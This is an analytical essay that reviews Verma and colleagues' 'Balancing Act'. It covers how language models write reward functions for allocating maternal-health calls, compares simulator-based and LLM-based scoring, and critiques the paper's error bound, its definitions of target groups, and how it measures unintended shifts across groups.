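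Finding the best plan for thousands of people is computationally intractable, so Verma and colleagues use a standard approximation called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the extra reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. The planner calls the women with the highest indices. Raising the reward for a group generally makes its members more worth calling.

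This setting is convenient for comparing judges of reward code. The computer calculates the policy directly instead of learning it by trial and error, so an unlucky training run can't make good code look bad. The setting also requires little computing power. Generating 360 candidate functions for one simulated population took about three hours on a computer with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, mostly because of limits on calls to the language model.

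Requests with two parts are harder to encode than they look. If $s$ is 1 in the good state, and $L$ and $O$ are 1 for low-income and older women respectively, then "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" could become either

$$R' = s \cdot L \cdot O \quad\text{or}\quad R'' = s \cdot L + s \cdot O.$$

Reward code meant to favor older and poor women can be written in two ways. One rewards only women who are both older and poor, while the other rewards women in either group and counts those in both twice. A sample program in *Balancing Act* takes the first approach to a request to favor young mothers and those with little education, so it gives no reward for a young mother who finished school. Most English speakers would probably expect the second approach.

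Even when the reward code is sensible, more calls for one group usually mean fewer for the other. Behari and colleagues let the language model choose among its own reward functions by looking at the simulated results. Verma and colleagues found these choices unpredictable. Sometimes the model chose a function that strongly favoured one group, and sometimes it chose one that was worse for both groups than another candidate. They therefore still had the language model write the functions, but chose among them in a separate step with explicit scores.

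### Two ways to score a candidate

The *simulator scorer* works in four steps:

1. It splits the request into its parts, such as "prioritize low-income women" and "prioritize older women".
2. A language model writes a separate reward function for each part, using a version of the earlier system.
3. The simulator allocates calls according to the candidate reward function and adds up the reward that results under each of the separate functions.
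4. It expresses each total as a change from the default policy. If the low-income function gives 500 under the default and 600 under the candidate, the score is 0.2.

The *language-model scorer* replaces the last three steps with a rating. The model receives one part of the request, the candidate code, and the simulated benefits for every category of age, income and education, then rates the match from 1 to 5.

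So the language model doesn't have to predict what the code will do. If the simulator did better, that would show that calculating a score from simulated outcomes works better than giving a model those outcomes and the code to judge. It wouldn't show how well a model judges the code alone. Rerunning the language-model scorer without the simulated benefits in its prompt would have tested this. The reward functions are single lines with no comments, which would remove one known source of bias in language-model judges.

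A fixed rule then combines the scores for the two parts. The *utilitarian* rule picks the candidate with the highest sum, the *Nash* rule the highest product, and the *egalitarian* rule the highest minimum. If one candidate scores 5 and 2 and another scores 3 and 3, the first wins by sum (7 to 6) and by product (10 to 9), and the second wins by minimum (3 to 2). This lets the health worker see the trade-off and choose the rule.

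### The simulator scorer's lead

Verma and colleagues used Gemini Pro to write 20 candidates for each request, four in each of five rounds. They tested 12 two-part requests, covering every combination of high and low values for two of three features. For both the health data and a synthetic domain, they ran each request on 15 simulated populations of 2,100 people, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Each figure below is an average over those 180 cases of the percentage change in benefit relative to the default policy, either summed over the two groups in the request or for the group that did worse.

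| Method | Health data: sum | Health data: worse group | Synthetic data: sum | Synthetic data: worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writes one function | −0.9 | −7.3 | −0.3 | −15.2 |
| Earlier system | 6.2 | −5.3 | 3.9 | −7.8 |
| Earlier system with extra guidance | 4.3 | −5.0 | 7.6 | −9.3 |
| Language-model scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 | −6.5 | 14.3 | −4.0 |
| Language-model scorer, Nash | −0.7 | −9.9 | 9.5 | −6.0 |
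| Language-model scorer, egalitarian | 8.2 | −1.6 | 11.4 | −4.9 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 | 28.9 | −2.3 |
| Simulator scorer, Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 | 28.3 | −4.1 |
| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 | −1.2 |

The simulator scorer selected better rewards than the language-model scorer with every rule and on both kinds of data. On the health data, it was the only method that, on average, improved on the default even for the worse-off group.

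Verma and colleagues also say that the language-model scorer beat all three baselines. This is true throughout the synthetic data but only partly for the health data. With the utilitarian rule, the scorer's sum was 2.5 points above the earlier system's, but the standard errors were 1.3 and 1.6, so the difference could be chance. Its worse-off group also did slightly less well. With the Nash rule, the scorer did worse than the earlier system on both measures. The evidence for the scorer is clearest with the egalitarian rule, where the worse-off group lost 1.6% instead of about 5%.

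Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. Two ratings from 1 to 5 have only nine possible totals, so some of the 20 candidates must tie. The simulator's scores are much finer-grained. Asking for a rating out of 100 might help, if the model can use the extra precision.

The baselines may also have been given contradictory prompts. In one sample prompt in *Balancing Act*, the stated aim is to help people with a low value of one feature, but the final question is which function is best for people with high education. Another begins with high education and ends with low education. These could be copying errors in the appendix, but if the experiments used such prompts, the baselines would have had difficulty choosing well.

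### How much a wrong score can cost

Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that inaccurate scores can do. Let $s(R)$ be the list of true scores for candidate $R$, and $\tilde{s}(R)$ the scores that the system sees. Suppose that no score is wrong by more than a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha\, s(R) \le \tilde{s}(R) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, s(R).$$

Let $f$ be the rule that combines the scores, either an average (ordinary or geometric) or a minimum. The proof relies on two properties of $f$: raising a score never lowers the result, and multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the result by that number. The combined score is therefore also wrong by at most a factor $\alpha$.

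If $R^*$ is the best candidate by the true scores and $\hat{R}$ is the one the system picks, then

$$f(s(\hat{R})) \ge \alpha f(\tilde{s}(\hat{R})) \ge \alpha f(\tilde{s}(R^*)) \ge \alpha^2 f(s(R^*)).$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the system picked the candidate with the highest observed score. The share of the best candidate's welfare that is lost is therefore at most $1 - \alpha^2$.

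This guarantee is loose for ratings from 1 to 5. Reading a true 3 as a 4 means $\alpha = 0.75$, so the loss could be as much as $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 0.44. Reading a true 1 as a 2 means $\alpha = 0.5$ and a possible loss of 0.75. The worst error determines $\alpha$, and with 20 candidates and two parts to each request, there are 40 ratings to get right. A loss of 0.75 can occur if a candidate that deserves 4 and one that deserves 1 both receive a 2, because the system may pick the second and lose three quarters of the available score.

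The bound also depends on how the scale is labelled. If the same five levels were numbered 11 to 15, confusing the lowest two would give $\alpha = 11/12$ and a maximum loss of 0.16. The guarantee would look much better, even though the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would pick the same candidates as before.

The simulator scorer has a bigger problem. Its scores measure change from the default, so they are negative whenever a group does worse, but the combining rules and the proof both require strictly positive scores. Verma and colleagues don't explain how to reconcile the two. For a true score of −0.1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition would require the observed score to be at least −0.05 and at most −0.2, which is impossible.

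Negative scores could also make the Nash rule favor a harmful candidate. A candidate that harms the two groups by 30% and 20% has a product of $(-0.3)(-0.2) = 0.06$, which is higher than the 0.04 of a candidate that helps both by 20%. The Nash results in the table are close to the utilitarian ones, so the researchers' software probably avoids this somehow.

One fix is to use the ratio to the default, so that an improvement of 20% becomes 1.2. The bound then applies as long as the separate reward functions are positive. But it limits the loss as a share of the full 1.2, and the default policy alone would score 1. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the chosen candidate could score as little as $1.2 \times 0.95^2$, or about 1.08, which would lose more than half of the improvement.

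### What counts as low income

To compare the methods, Verma and colleagues needed a measure of success that didn't just reuse the simulator scorer's numbers. They took "low" and "high" to mean the most extreme category, so "low income" meant the lowest of seven income brackets and "older" meant the 51-to-60 age group. They then measured the change in benefit for that category.

The measure is clear but narrow. In the sample program for young mothers with little education, "young" covers ages 10 to 30 and "low education" covers the two lowest of seven levels. The measure would count only ages 10 to 20 and the lowest level, so it would leave out some of the people the code was written to help. Extreme categories can also be very small. In one printed simulation, women aged 51 to 60 account for about 1% of the total benefit, so a few calls could produce a large percentage change.

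Verma and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader definitions and report similar trends. The simulator scorer does stay ahead, but the sums for the health data change a great deal:

| Method | Most extreme category | Two most extreme | Three most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 6.2 | −0.5 | −8.7 |
| Language-model scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 | −0.6 | −8.3 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 21.5 | 10.6 | −3.4 |
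| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 11.5 | 7.9 | −0.4 |

With the broadest definition, every method in the study left the two groups worse off in total than if nobody had made a request. Counting three of the five age groups as "young" or "old" is too broad, but counting three of seven income brackets as "low income" is plausible. Whether the reward code matched the request therefore depends on how the group is defined, which the request didn't specify.

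The simulator scorer has a similar problem, because a language model also wrote the reward functions that the scorer uses as standards. If the model takes "low income" to mean the lowest bracket, the simulator's score is almost the same as the researchers' measure of success, so the scorer will do well. If the model picks the wrong group, the simulator's scores will be very precise but will measure the wrong thing.

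*Balancing Act* contains a clear example of such an error. Asked to focus on young mothers by age, the language model returned this:

```
state * agent_feats[7]
```

In the list of features, numbers 0 to 4 are age groups, and number 7 is an education level for people who completed between six and nine years of school. A person with the list would notice the misreading in seconds. The system generates 20 functions for each part of a request and checks simulated results before choosing one, so it might not choose the function containing this line. But a misreading shared by most of the 20 could easily become the standard. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator scorer can get worse when it has no good reward functions for the separate parts, and they give this as one reason for having the language-model scorer.

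The test was also unusually favourable to the simulator scorer, which used the same invented call effects as the final measure. ARMMAN's data show how people's listening changes without a call, but calls are too rare to estimate their effect reliably. The researchers therefore generated the effects themselves and made them depend on age, income and education. With real calls, the simulator would sometimes be wrong about who benefits, and its lead would probably shrink, though the language-model scorer relies on the same simulated results. No health worker judged the outcomes, and the researchers didn't deploy the system.

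### Side effects on other groups

One fault reported in *Balancing Act* would have been almost impossible to find by reading the reward code. After a request to prioritize people with low income, the earlier system chose a reward function that helped them but reduced the benefit to highly educated people, although the request didn't mention education. The benefit fell because income and education are correlated in the population and the number of calls was fixed.

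Verma and colleagues measured such shifts with the *earth mover's distance*, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. For every feature the request didn't mention, they compared the distribution of benefits under each chosen reward function with the distribution under the default function. A distance of 0 means no change. They then tried adding a request to keep those distributions the same. The results below are for the health data and include six one-part requests as well as the 12 two-part ones.

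| Method | Change in benefit for requested groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Earlier system, asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Simulator scorer | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Simulator scorer, with shifts penalized | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The full system reduced unintended shift to 0.099, from 0.302 in the earlier system. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same scorer and show a reduction of about 69%. Better selection alone didn't help, since the simulator scorer caused slightly more unintended shift than the earlier system when nothing directed it to avoid that shift.

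The language model in the earlier system received the simulated benefits for each category, the same figures for the default policy, and a written instruction to avoid large shifts. The distance fell only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the requested groups lost nearly all their gains. Comparing 19 categories by reading the figures is hard, but a computer can calculate the distance exactly.

The requested groups did better when the scorer also had to avoid shifts, which is odd. If the scorer had been choosing from the same candidates by the researchers' own measure, an extra objective could only have lowered the result on that measure or left it unchanged. The 2.2-point difference might be chance, since the standard errors are about 0.9 each. The added request may also have changed the candidates that the language model wrote. Or the reward functions that the simulator uses as standards may differ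 enough from the final measure for a second objective to correct some of the resulting mistakes.

Prioritizing particular groups also reduced the total benefit, by 6.2% with the earlier system and 5.4% with the simulator scorer. Adding a request to maximize the total benefit shrank the 5.4% drop to 3.9%, but it also lowered the gain for the prioritized groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

A simulation can measure these shifts but can't show whether they are faults. A health worker who asks for more calls to low-income women may be happy for highly educated women to get fewer. On ROSETTA's form, annotators say how they feel about any change they hadn't requested. In the health programme, someone would have to show the health worker how calls shifted across education levels before asking whether the reward code did what she meant.
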